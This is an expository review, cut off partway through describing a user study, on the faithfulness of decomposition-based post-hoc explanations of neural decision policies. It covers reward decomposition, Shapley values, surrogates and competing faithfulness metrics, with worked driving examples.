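# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations of neural decision policies: what decomposition-based explanations can and cannot be trusted to show

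## Learned policies and explanations by parts

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a neural network's behaviour, made after training, for a network that was not designed to provide one. Engineers have trained neural networks to choose actions in games, robot control and financial trading, and the calculation behind each action involves too many numbers for anyone to follow. Many post-hoc explanations of these networks are decompositions, which present a decision as a combination, usually a sum, of a few parts that a person can read, such as kinds of reward, features of the input or past cases. A decomposition is faithful to the degree that it is true of the network, and it can be easy to read without being faithful.

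### Policies, returns and scores

Neural networks that make decisions are usually trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. At each step, the network receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, treats a state as a set of features, each with a value, and many explanations rely on that form.

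In a simple example, a neural network controls a vehicle using three features: the vehicle's speed, the distance to the truck ahead, and whether the neighbouring lane is free. The truck is slow and 30 metres away, and the network outputs action scores of 3.0 for keeping speed, 4.0 for braking and 3.5 for turning into the other lane. The vehicle takes the action with the highest score, so it brakes. The margin is the chosen action's score minus the runner-up's, here 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the action, but adding 0.6 to the score for turning would make the vehicle change lanes. An explanation of why it braked therefore has to account for the margin, not just the score of 4.0.

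What the scores mean depends on the training. Often they estimate the return, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define as the discounted sum of all future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return, or discounted sum of rewards, from taking that action and then following the policy. Suppose braking leads to rewards of 1, 2 and 4 if the truck stays slow and 2, 4 and 4 if it speeds up, with no rewards after that. With γ = 0.5, a low value chosen for easy arithmetic, the returns are 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3 and 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5. If both futures are equally likely, the Q-value of braking is 4.

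*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two standard designs for learned policies. A deep Q-network estimates the Q-values of all actions at once, and the vehicle takes the action with the highest estimate, whether or not the estimates of future return are accurate. The other design adjusts the action probabilities directly, and its scores need not estimate any return. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so scores of 3.0, 4.0 and 3.5 become probabilities of about 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31.

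### Readable policies and explanations after the fact

Some policies need no separate explanation. If there are only a few states and actions, training can produce a table of Q-values. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that a user can see from this table why one action is better than another. A small decision tree can also be read directly. *TREX* (2026) calls this kind of explainability "intrinsic" and contrasts it with the post-hoc kind, where a separate method interprets an opaque policy after training. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the policy, it can differ from what the policy actually does.

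Papers disagree on whether a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree fitted to imitate a trained network, is an interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, count surrogates among interpretable policies because the resulting model is readable. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, call them post-hoc. The second usage suits questions of faithfulness better. A tree becomes the policy if it replaces the network, but while the network still makes the decisions, the tree only describes it. Saulières found 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one.

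### A score as a sum

Write S(s, a) for the score of action a in state s. A decomposition into n components has the form

S(s, a) = c₁(s, a) + c₂(s, a) + … + cₙ(s, a) + e(s, a).

A component is one of the readable parts, and its contribution, c, is the amount it adds to or subtracts from the score. The last term, e, is the leftover that the components do not account for. Subtracting the formula for turning from the formula for braking also decomposes the margin component by component.

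Suppose the designers of the vehicle gave it rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and for rough driving, and suppose the scores split like this, with no leftover:

| Action | Progress | Collisions | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 9.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Brake | 5.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Turn | 8.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Brake minus turn | −3.0 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

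The bottom row explains the decision. Turning would bring 3.0 more in progress, but braking avoids 2.5 in expected collision penalties and 1.0 in discomfort, so braking scores 0.5 higher overall. If someone dropped the comfort column to shorten the explanation, the two remaining contributions would sum to −0.5, which favours turning. Each remaining number would still be correct, but the explanation would point to the wrong action because the omitted 1.0 is twice the 0.5 margin.

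Theory can sometimes limit how much of a value a decomposition leaves out. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits a Q-value by the time step at which reward is expected and stops after H steps. For rewards between −1 and 1, the omitted part has a magnitude of at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, stopping after 20 steps can leave out as much as 1.22, enough to outweigh a margin of 0.5. Stopping after 50 steps lowers the limit to about 0.05.

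### Five kinds of component

Cheng and colleagues classify explanation methods by what they single out: features of the input, critical moments in an episode, influential training data, or the model itself. Critical moments are parts of an episode, not of a single decision, so they do not count as decomposition here. The rest of their scheme, with reward types added, yields five kinds of component, each suited to a different question.

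The components in the table above are reward types, which are used to explain what expected gains and losses put one action ahead of another. In the strategy-game example in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), damage to the enemy earns reward and damage to allies reduces it. An ordinary Q-value mixes such gains and losses into one number, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes. Reward decomposition instead learns a separate Q-function for each type and adds them up to choose the action. This is not strictly post-hoc, because the designer has to split the reward before learning starts, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out (Saulières's later survey has the same title). Ruggeri and colleagues avoid this requirement by learning extra value functions for a policy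 that is already fixed, and these can also be split by reward type. However, they are new estimates, and their sum need not equal the network's own score.

When the components are input features, such as the velocity of an autonomous vehicle in an example from Beechey and colleagues, the explanation aims to show what in the current situation moved the choice. Beechey and colleagues divide the credit by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result among those who produced it. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when the result being shared is an action's probability, the contributions add up to the difference between the probability with all features known and the probability with none known. Suppose the vehicle brakes with probability 0.51 in the present state and 0.15 when every feature is unknown. The difference of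 0.36 might split into +0.28 for the short distance, +0.11 for the speed and −0.03 for the free lane, which makes turning a little more attractive. For policies that take images as input, researchers more often use saliency maps, which colour the pixels that matter most. Saulières lists 32 works on saliency maps and 13 that explain single actions with SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values.

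A network in use outputs only its scores or the selected action. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for showing which training cases support a choice between two actions and which count against it. The method gives each training case a coefficient, computed from the network's internal representations of that case and the current input, and multiplies it by the difference between the two actions' returns in that case. If braking returned 5 and turning returned 2 in a recorded case, a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.3 to the margin in favour of braking, and a coefficient of −0.1 subtracts 0.3. These contributions sum to the margin of a linear model fitted on top of the network's representation, and they do not account for the gap between that model and the network.

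Internal features are an attempt to interpret the layers of intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its scores. Single numbers in a layer are a poor guide to what the network has worked out. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations, rewrites each layer's output as a sum of directions, only a few of them active at a time. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied one to a frozen policy for a game in which the player sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. One feature was active when the policy opened an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. That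 move is right under one rule and wrong under the other, and it succeeded about half the time, so the feature seems to mark a first guess at the rule. The parts in this kind of decomposition add up to an internal vector, not an action score. The rest of the network still computes the action from that vector, although Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the features to the scores.

The last kind of component is a rule taken from a surrogate, for a person who wants to predict the policy across many states. Qian and colleagues ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes, recorded the states it visited and the actions it took, and fitted decision trees and linear models to these records. Trees are the most common choice, used in 17 of the 34 surrogate works Saulières counted. Where actions are continuous, such as how hard to brake, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues divide the states into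 regions and fit a linear formula in each. For the vehicle, one such rule might set the braking force to 0.2 + 0.03 × speed − 0.01 × gap when the gap is under 40 metres and the speed is above 15 metres per second. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, the force is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.5, and these three terms are contributions to the surrogate's output. If the network brakes with a force of 0.7 in that state, the missing 0.2 is leftover.

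### Why the parts need checking

The reader of an explanation cannot see the computation it describes. A passenger who receives the table of reward types sees only three scores and some columns of numbers. A table with different entries but the same row sums would look just as convincing.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, compared the fluency of explanations with their faithfulness. They trained three policies with different preferences to play Crafter, an open-world game, and had language models write explanations of the policies' behaviour. From each explanation, another language model derived five predictions of the form "change the state in this way and the policy will take that action", which the researchers checked by running the policy. Three methods that did not verify their explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14 to 18 per cent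 of their predictions came true. When the system first tested its draft claims against the policy, the figure rose to 46 per cent, with fluency almost unchanged at 0.97. Fluency is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. The low scores do not show that decompositions themselves are unfaithful, because the explanations were prose written in part from feature attributions and other tools.

Researchers seldom test explanation methods against one another. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 compare their method's explanations with those of another. Four checks are in common use:

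- Reconstruction: add the components back together and measure how far the result lies from the policy's scores or internal activations.
- Action agreement: count the share of states in which the explanation and the policy pick the same action.
- Ranking overlap: compare the explanation's order of importance among components with another order, for instance one known in advance.
- Intervention: change an input or an internal component on purpose and observe what the policy then does.

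According to Cheng and colleagues, the common way to test the fidelity of a policy's explanation is to intervene by removing whatever the explanation marks as critical, then measure how far the policy's performance falls.

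## What faithfulness means and what an explanation can be faithful to

If a policy does worse after losing a feature, it needed that feature to do well. The result does not show whether the feature made the vehicle brake instead of turning, or whether the vehicle would have braked on that feature alone. An explanation could be right about one of these and wrong about the others, and researchers use "faithfulness" to mean being right about any of them.

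### Faithful, convincing, correct and simple

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. They wrote about language processing, but the distinction applies equally to policies. A network that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones tends to produce plausible text, but it isn't trained to make that text accurate about the model it describes. In their worst case, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

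People's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do a task better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model had used.

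*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measured both properties, though on text classifiers, not policies. For film reviews, it compared attention weights, which a network computes internally, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs. Attention weights matched the evidence that human readers had marked more closely, scoring 0.42 out of 1 against 0.28 for LIME. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.19 on average, against 0.13 for attention. On two of the seven datasets LIME did better on both measures, so the same method can be stronger on both properties.

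Faithfulness is also separate from how good the policy is. If the vehicle brakes because it mistakes a shadow for a truck, a faithful explanation will identify the shadow as the cause. If that seems absurd, the fault is in the policy, not the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring explanations against human answers about what the model should have used, because a test of faithfulness has to work for wrong decisions as well as right ones.

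Simplicity is a separate property. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) measures sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and treats low sensitivity as one form of simplicity. An explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity gives the same numbers for every input, so it contains no information about any particular decision. But some simplification can help. In the same paper, averaging explanations over nearby inputs made them, in most cases, both less sensitive and more accurate about the model's responses.

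Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will be wrong about the model in some cases. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep looking for them. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of the input space. An explanation of the vehicle's policy might describe it accurately on motorways and poorly at junctions, and it would still be useful on motorways.

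### An incomplete requirement

Degrees of faithfulness need a scale, and in 2020 there was no agreed one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that papers devised their own tests, which rested on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, a surrogate that picks different actions from the policy is unfaithful.
- A model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. On this assumption, an explanation that changes when the input and the decision barely change is unfaithful.
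- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. On this assumption, researchers can delete the top-ranked parts and expect the decision to change.

None of these is a definition, and the third fails whenever features interact.

In a second paper from the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the faithfulness requirement itself "vague and incomplete". They discuss text classifiers in which a selector network picks out some words and a predictor network sees only those words and gives the answer. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by selecting words near the start of a review for "positive" and near the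 end for "negative".

To see whether the selections carried such information, they trained another classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, it was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. The accepted definition would allow the predictors to use the positions, though these results don't prove that they did.

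Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers take a highlight to mean more than the definition guarantees. A reader may think the highlighted words support the decision, are enough for it, or include everything that influenced it, and one of these can be true while another is false. They therefore want designers to first determine what readers will infer from an explanation, and then build the system so that the inference is true.

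Contributions to a policy's decision have the same problem. In the earlier example, the short distance to the truck contributed +0.28 to the probability of braking. Readers may take this to mean that the probability would fall by 0.28 without that feature, that distance mattered more than speed, or that the short distance alone would have been enough to make the vehicle brake, but the number does not show which interpretation is right.

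### Acting, earning and predicting

Explanations of a policy can also differ in what the features are contributing to. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three targets: behaviour, or how the policy acts; outcome, or the return it actually gets; and prediction, or an estimate of that return. The distinction grew out of a criticism in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) that earlier researchers had applied the SHAP software to policies in some studies and to estimates of return in others, without working out what the resulting numbers meant.

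All three explanations use the same formula. Let v(C) be the quantity of interest when only the features in a set C are available, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. Put another way, reveal the features one at a time, note how much v changes when feature i appears, and average that change over all possible orders. As before, the contributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features). The targets differ only in the choice of v:

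- Behaviour: v(C) is the probability of the action, averaged over the states that the policy visits and that share the values of the features in C.
- Outcome: v(C) is the expected return if the policy has to act on the features in C alone whenever it is in this state, but sees everything in all other states.
- Prediction: v(C) is the estimated return, averaged over the same states as for behaviour.

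Exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. A 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper has 16 features and therefore 65,536 sets, and Beechey and colleagues treat this as close to the feasible limit. For larger problems, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trains networks to estimate the values, which adds estimation errors to the explanation.

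One of their examples shows how far the three explanations can diverge. A vehicle finds its way by road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles; the second points left and gives 2 miles. The vehicle turns right, then left, and arrives. Each action costs 1 and arrival pays 10, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by a route of the same length. At the first junction, the values are:

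| Features available | Probability of turning right | Return obtained | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Arrow only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Contribution of each feature | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Two features can be ordered in two ways, so each change has a weight of ½. The arrow's contribution to behaviour is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. Its contribution to the prediction is ½(8 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8) = −0.25, because a right arrow appears only at the junction farther from the destination. Its contribution to the outcome is zero, because both turns are equally good.

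Each column adds up exactly, so an exact sum cannot be used to tell which target an explanation is about. Someone who took the −0.25 as a reason against turning right would be badly misled. A reader could also wrongly take a zero contribution to mean that a feature doesn't matter. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every state and no square contributes to it. Yet the opponent may have two in a row, and a player who could not see those squares might fail to block and lose. The outcome explanation gives those two squares the most credit.

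The table also gives the distance half the credit for the turn, even though Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that follows the arrow and ignores the distance. This happens because "10 miles" only ever appears with a right arrow, so knowing the distance reveals the arrow. An alternative is to fill in missing features independently of the known ones. Then knowing the distance alone leaves the probability of turning right at 0.5, and the contributions become +0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance. This version never credits a feature that the policy ignores, but it depends on how the policy would respond to signs that do not exist, such as a left arrow with 10 miles, which is why Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first version. I would not call either one the faithful version in general, because the first describes what the features reveal about the action, while the second describes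 which inputs the policy uses, which is what an engineer who wants to remove the distance reader needs to know.

The distinction also matters for the deep Q-networks described earlier, whose action scores are predictions of return. A feature that raises every action's score equally changes the predicted returns but not which action is chosen.

### What a measure of faithfulness has to fix

There are several ways to test an explanation against a given target. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight existing measures in a common form. Each measure specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each comparison, and how to combine the judgments into one number. Three of the eight are enough to show how much depends on these choices. Below, s(x) is the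 model's score for input x.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, tests whether the contributions predict changes in the score. It draws a change I to the input at random, from a distribution that the researcher chooses, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of [ I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]².

Here I·φ is the change that the explanation implies, with each feature's importance multiplied by the change in that feature. Lower is better.

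The other two measures, in the form that DeYoung and colleagues gave them, apply to a set R of selected features:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed).

A lower sufficiency value is better because the selected features should support the score by themselves, and a higher comprehensiveness value is better because removing them should lower the score.

| Measure | Comparisons | Judged favourable | Aggregation |
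|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered inputs | Contributions match the change in score | Average squared error |
| Sufficiency | One input, with only the selected features | Score stays high | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | One input, without the selected features | Score falls | None needed |

A small example shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose the score for braking is

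s = 0.6 max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 x₃,

where x₁ and x₂ are two sensors that each report a truck ahead, and x₃ reports a wet road. All three inputs are 1, so the score is 1.0. Removing an input sets it to 0. If an explanation may name only one feature, should it be the first sensor or the wet road?

| Feature named | Score if only this is kept | Sufficiency (low is better) | Score if this is removed | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
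|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, first sensor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| x₃, wet road | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first sensor ranks above the wet road on sufficiency but below it on comprehensiveness, with no measurement error in either. The first sensor alone can support more of the score than the wet road alone can, but removing it lowers the score less because the second sensor reports the same truck.

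Allowing the explanation to name two features does not remove the conflict. Together, x₁ and x₃ have a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.4, while the two sensors have a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6. Only an explanation that names all three features does best on both measures, but it does not select among them.

Infidelity can even rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which inputs the comparisons remove. Two attributions for the same score are (0, 0, 0.4), which is how much the score falls when each input is removed alone, and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which are the Shapley values. If the comparisons remove one input at a time, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the second has (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06. If the only comparison removes all three inputs, the score falls by 1.0. The Shapley values sum to 1.0, so their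 infidelity is 0, whereas the first attribution sums to 0.4 and has an infidelity of 0.36. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that removing features singly favours the one-at-a-time attribution, and that a certain weighting over sets of features favours Shapley values.

Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a score with four inputs and compared three attributions for it. One attribution ranks first on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The score never falls when an input is switched on, so these changes in ranking do not depend on a strange model.

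*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which concerns networks that take graphs as input, combines the two measures. It defines the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, both scored so that higher is better. In the braking example, one could measure sufficiency as the share of the score that a feature preserves on its own, and necessity as the share lost when it is removed. The first sensor then gets the harmonic mean of 0.6 and 0, which is 0, and the wet road gets 0.4. This produces a single answer, but it treats a sensor that has a backup as irrelevant, which would be a poor choice for someone who wants to know why the vehicle noticed the truck.

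### Is the notion too loose to use?

One response is to give up on measuring faithfulness, at least for now. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested existing measures on decision trees, where they could read off explanations that were correct by construction. The measures should have given these explanations perfect scores, but all of them indicated a lack of fidelity, and even the best was 30 per cent away from the expected value. They conclude that such measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

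Shanklin and colleagues reply that the measures disagree because the general requirement of accuracy does not specify which claim must be accurate, and a list of features or contributions does not specify one either. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, so there is no reason to expect them to agree, and a better instrument would not change that. Each use requires an argument that the chosen comparisons, judging rule and aggregation fit the explanation's purpose.

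They test this on credit decisions. A US lender that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values, relative to an approved applicant. Some of the choices in this procedure can be justified. For example, the notice should tell applicants where they fell short, so it makes sense to compare them with someone who only just qualified.

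Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a mistake in the records, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case, but it fails when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty. Changing only one then does nothing, so both would score zero, as in the two-sensor example. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting does not settle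 which of the two methods to use.

I find their reply convincing about the conflict between measures. In the braking example, both numbers are true, but they answer different questions. An engineer who asks whether the vehicle can manage without the first sensor needs the comprehensiveness figure, while one who asks whether that sensor can trigger braking by itself needs the result when only that sensor is kept. But the reply leaves two difficulties. First, the credit case shows that even a well-documented use may not settle every choice, and a developer who is free to choose after seeing the results can pick the most flattering measure. Second, justifying a measure does not show that it works. In the decision-tree result, some of the measures may have tested a claim other than the intended one, but others may have tested the right claim badly, for example because deleting part of an image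 produces an input unlike anything the model was trained on.

Shanklin and colleagues developed the framework for prediction models explained by feature contributions or selected features, and it takes the score s as given. For a policy, s could be the probability of an action, the margin or the return, and the road-sign example shows that these can give opposite answers. Anyone who applies these measures to a policy therefore has to justify the choice of s too.

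### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

A decomposition is therefore faithful or unfaithful only with respect to some claim. Claims about decompositions of policies fall roughly into four levels.

In the weakest sense, a decomposition is faithful if it gives the same action as the network. Suppose its parts add up to 1 for keeping speed, 9 for braking and 2 for turning. Braking has the highest total, and the vehicle does brake. But the network's actual scores of 3.0, 4.0 and 3.5 differ greatly from these totals, and the decomposition doesn't show that the decision between braking and turning was close.

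A stronger claim is that the explanation gives the same scores. The top action cannot change if every total is off by less than half the margin, which is 0.25 for the vehicle's margin of 0.5. But correct totals are little evidence that the entries are correct. For example, adding 2 to braking's progress entry and subtracting 2 from its collision entry would leave every total the same, but braking's progress penalty relative to turning would appear less than half as large. Impossibility results for additive attributions, covered in the discussion of exact sums, make this problem worse.

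The next claim is that the decomposition has the right components and that their contributions match how the score depends on them. Anyone making this claim has to state the target, the comparisons and the judging rule. In the example of the two sensors and the wet road, (0, 0, 0.4) correctly gives the effect of removing each input on its own, and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) correctly gives each input's share of the total, but neither correctly answers the other question. Sometimes the claim is only about the order of the components, and even then different methods often rank them differently.

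The strongest claim is that the network actually computes its score through the components in the decomposition. Comparing its scores on different inputs cannot establish this. When x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, max(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. One network might take the larger of the two sensor readings, while another adds them and subtracts their product to avoid counting the truck twice. Both give the same score for every input, so they have the same Shapley values, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They are a counterexample to the assumption that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Telling them apart requires changing something inside the network. With all inputs at 1, setting the product to zero in the second network raises its score from 1.0 to 1.6, whereas the first network has no product to change.

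## Exact sums and the many ways to split them

Two networks can compute the same score in different ways, and a single score can be split into many different sets of parts. A decomposition is exact if its parts add up to the quantity it explains. Exactness is easy to check, and for some methods easy to prove, but it rules out very little. Reward decomposition shows this most clearly, because researchers can calculate the correct parts in small problems.

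### Learning a value for each type of reward

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built agents from subagents to make complex agents easier to design. Each subagent learned its own Q-values from its own reward function. A central arbitrator added the subagents' Q-values for each action and chose the action with the highest sum. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) used the same arrangement to explain decisions. The designer writes the reward as a sum of types, R = R₁ + … + Rₙ, the environment returns each type separately, and the agent learns a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), for each. The user then compares two actions type by type, as in the earlier table for braking and turning.

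MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write out the proof that the parts add up to the whole. Fix a policy, and let E stand for the average over all the futures that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s and then obeys that policy. Then

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

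= E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

The second line replaces the reward with the sum of its types, and the third changes the order of addition. The fourth uses the linearity of expectation, meaning that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This holds even if the types are correlated, as progress and collisions surely are. The proof works only if E is the same average in every term, so all the parts have to refer to the same policy.

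As an example, suppose the vehicle behind the slow truck can only brake or turn, and that one more step follows. These are the expected rewards at each step:

| Step | Progress | Collisions | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| … then follow the truck | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| … or then overtake | 8 | −10 | −1 | −3 |
| Turn now | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| … then stay in the fast lane | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

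After braking, following the truck has the higher total, so that is what the policy does. With γ = 0.5, the progress part of braking is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The same calculation for the other entries gives:

| Action | Progress | Collisions | Comfort | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Turn | 4 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brake minus turn | −2 | +3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The totals alone give the same Q-values: 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for braking and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for turning. The vehicle brakes because avoiding 3 in collision penalties outweighs losing 2 in progress and 0.5 in comfort.

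With many reward types, the bottom row becomes too long to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by keeping the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Here the advantage of 3 for collisions exceeds the total disadvantage of 2.5, so one entry is enough. In the three-action table at the start, leaving out comfort made the explanation favour the wrong action. This rule would have kept comfort, because the advantage for collisions alone (2.5) does not outweigh the lost progress (3.0).

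### Exact sums with the wrong parts

An earlier training method, the hybrid reward architecture, breaks the condition that all parts refer to the same policy. It updates each type's Q-value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that type. In the example, the progress part of braking then assumes that the vehicle will overtake, while the collision part assumes that it will follow the truck:

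| Action | Progress | Collisions | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Turn | 4 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brake minus turn | +1 | +3 | −0.5 | +3.5 |

The vehicle cannot get both the progress from overtaking and the safety of following. It still brakes, and the explanation is wrong even though its parts add up exactly to the score the vehicle uses to choose. The explanation shows braking ahead by 1 on progress, when the vehicle will actually lose 2.

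Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by picking the next action once, by the highest summed Q-value, and updating every part assuming the agent will take that action. They proved that, when the Q-values are stored in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The proof does not extend to neural networks, so they tested those on a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the correct parts. Their method's average error fell to nearly zero, while the hybrid architecture's remained large. In the cell directly below the treasure, the hybrid agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Its estimate for gold was based on being able to collect the gold after hitting the wall, while its estimate for treasure was based on going up to take the treasure.

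*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes reward decomposition as faithfully representing the agent's decision model, but its driving and Pacman agents learned with the hybrid architecture. The bars shown to users added up to the scores that selected the actions, but each bar may not have been a good forecast of its type of reward.

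Another training method, Sarsa, evaluates every part under the same policy. This is the policy the agent follows during training, which includes random actions for exploration, so the parts can be wrong for the policy it follows afterwards. If the vehicle overtakes at random one time in ten after braking, the collision part of braking becomes 0.5 × 0.1 × (−10) = −0.5. Once training ends, the vehicle never overtakes, so the correct entry is 0.

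### What users learned from reward bars

This problem appeared in the user study in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Its 124 participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent chose one of four objects to attack. The researchers had trained it with Sarsa on six reward types, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw it with one of four displays: no explanation, saliency maps, a bar for each reward type, or both maps and bars. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric with four basic concepts.

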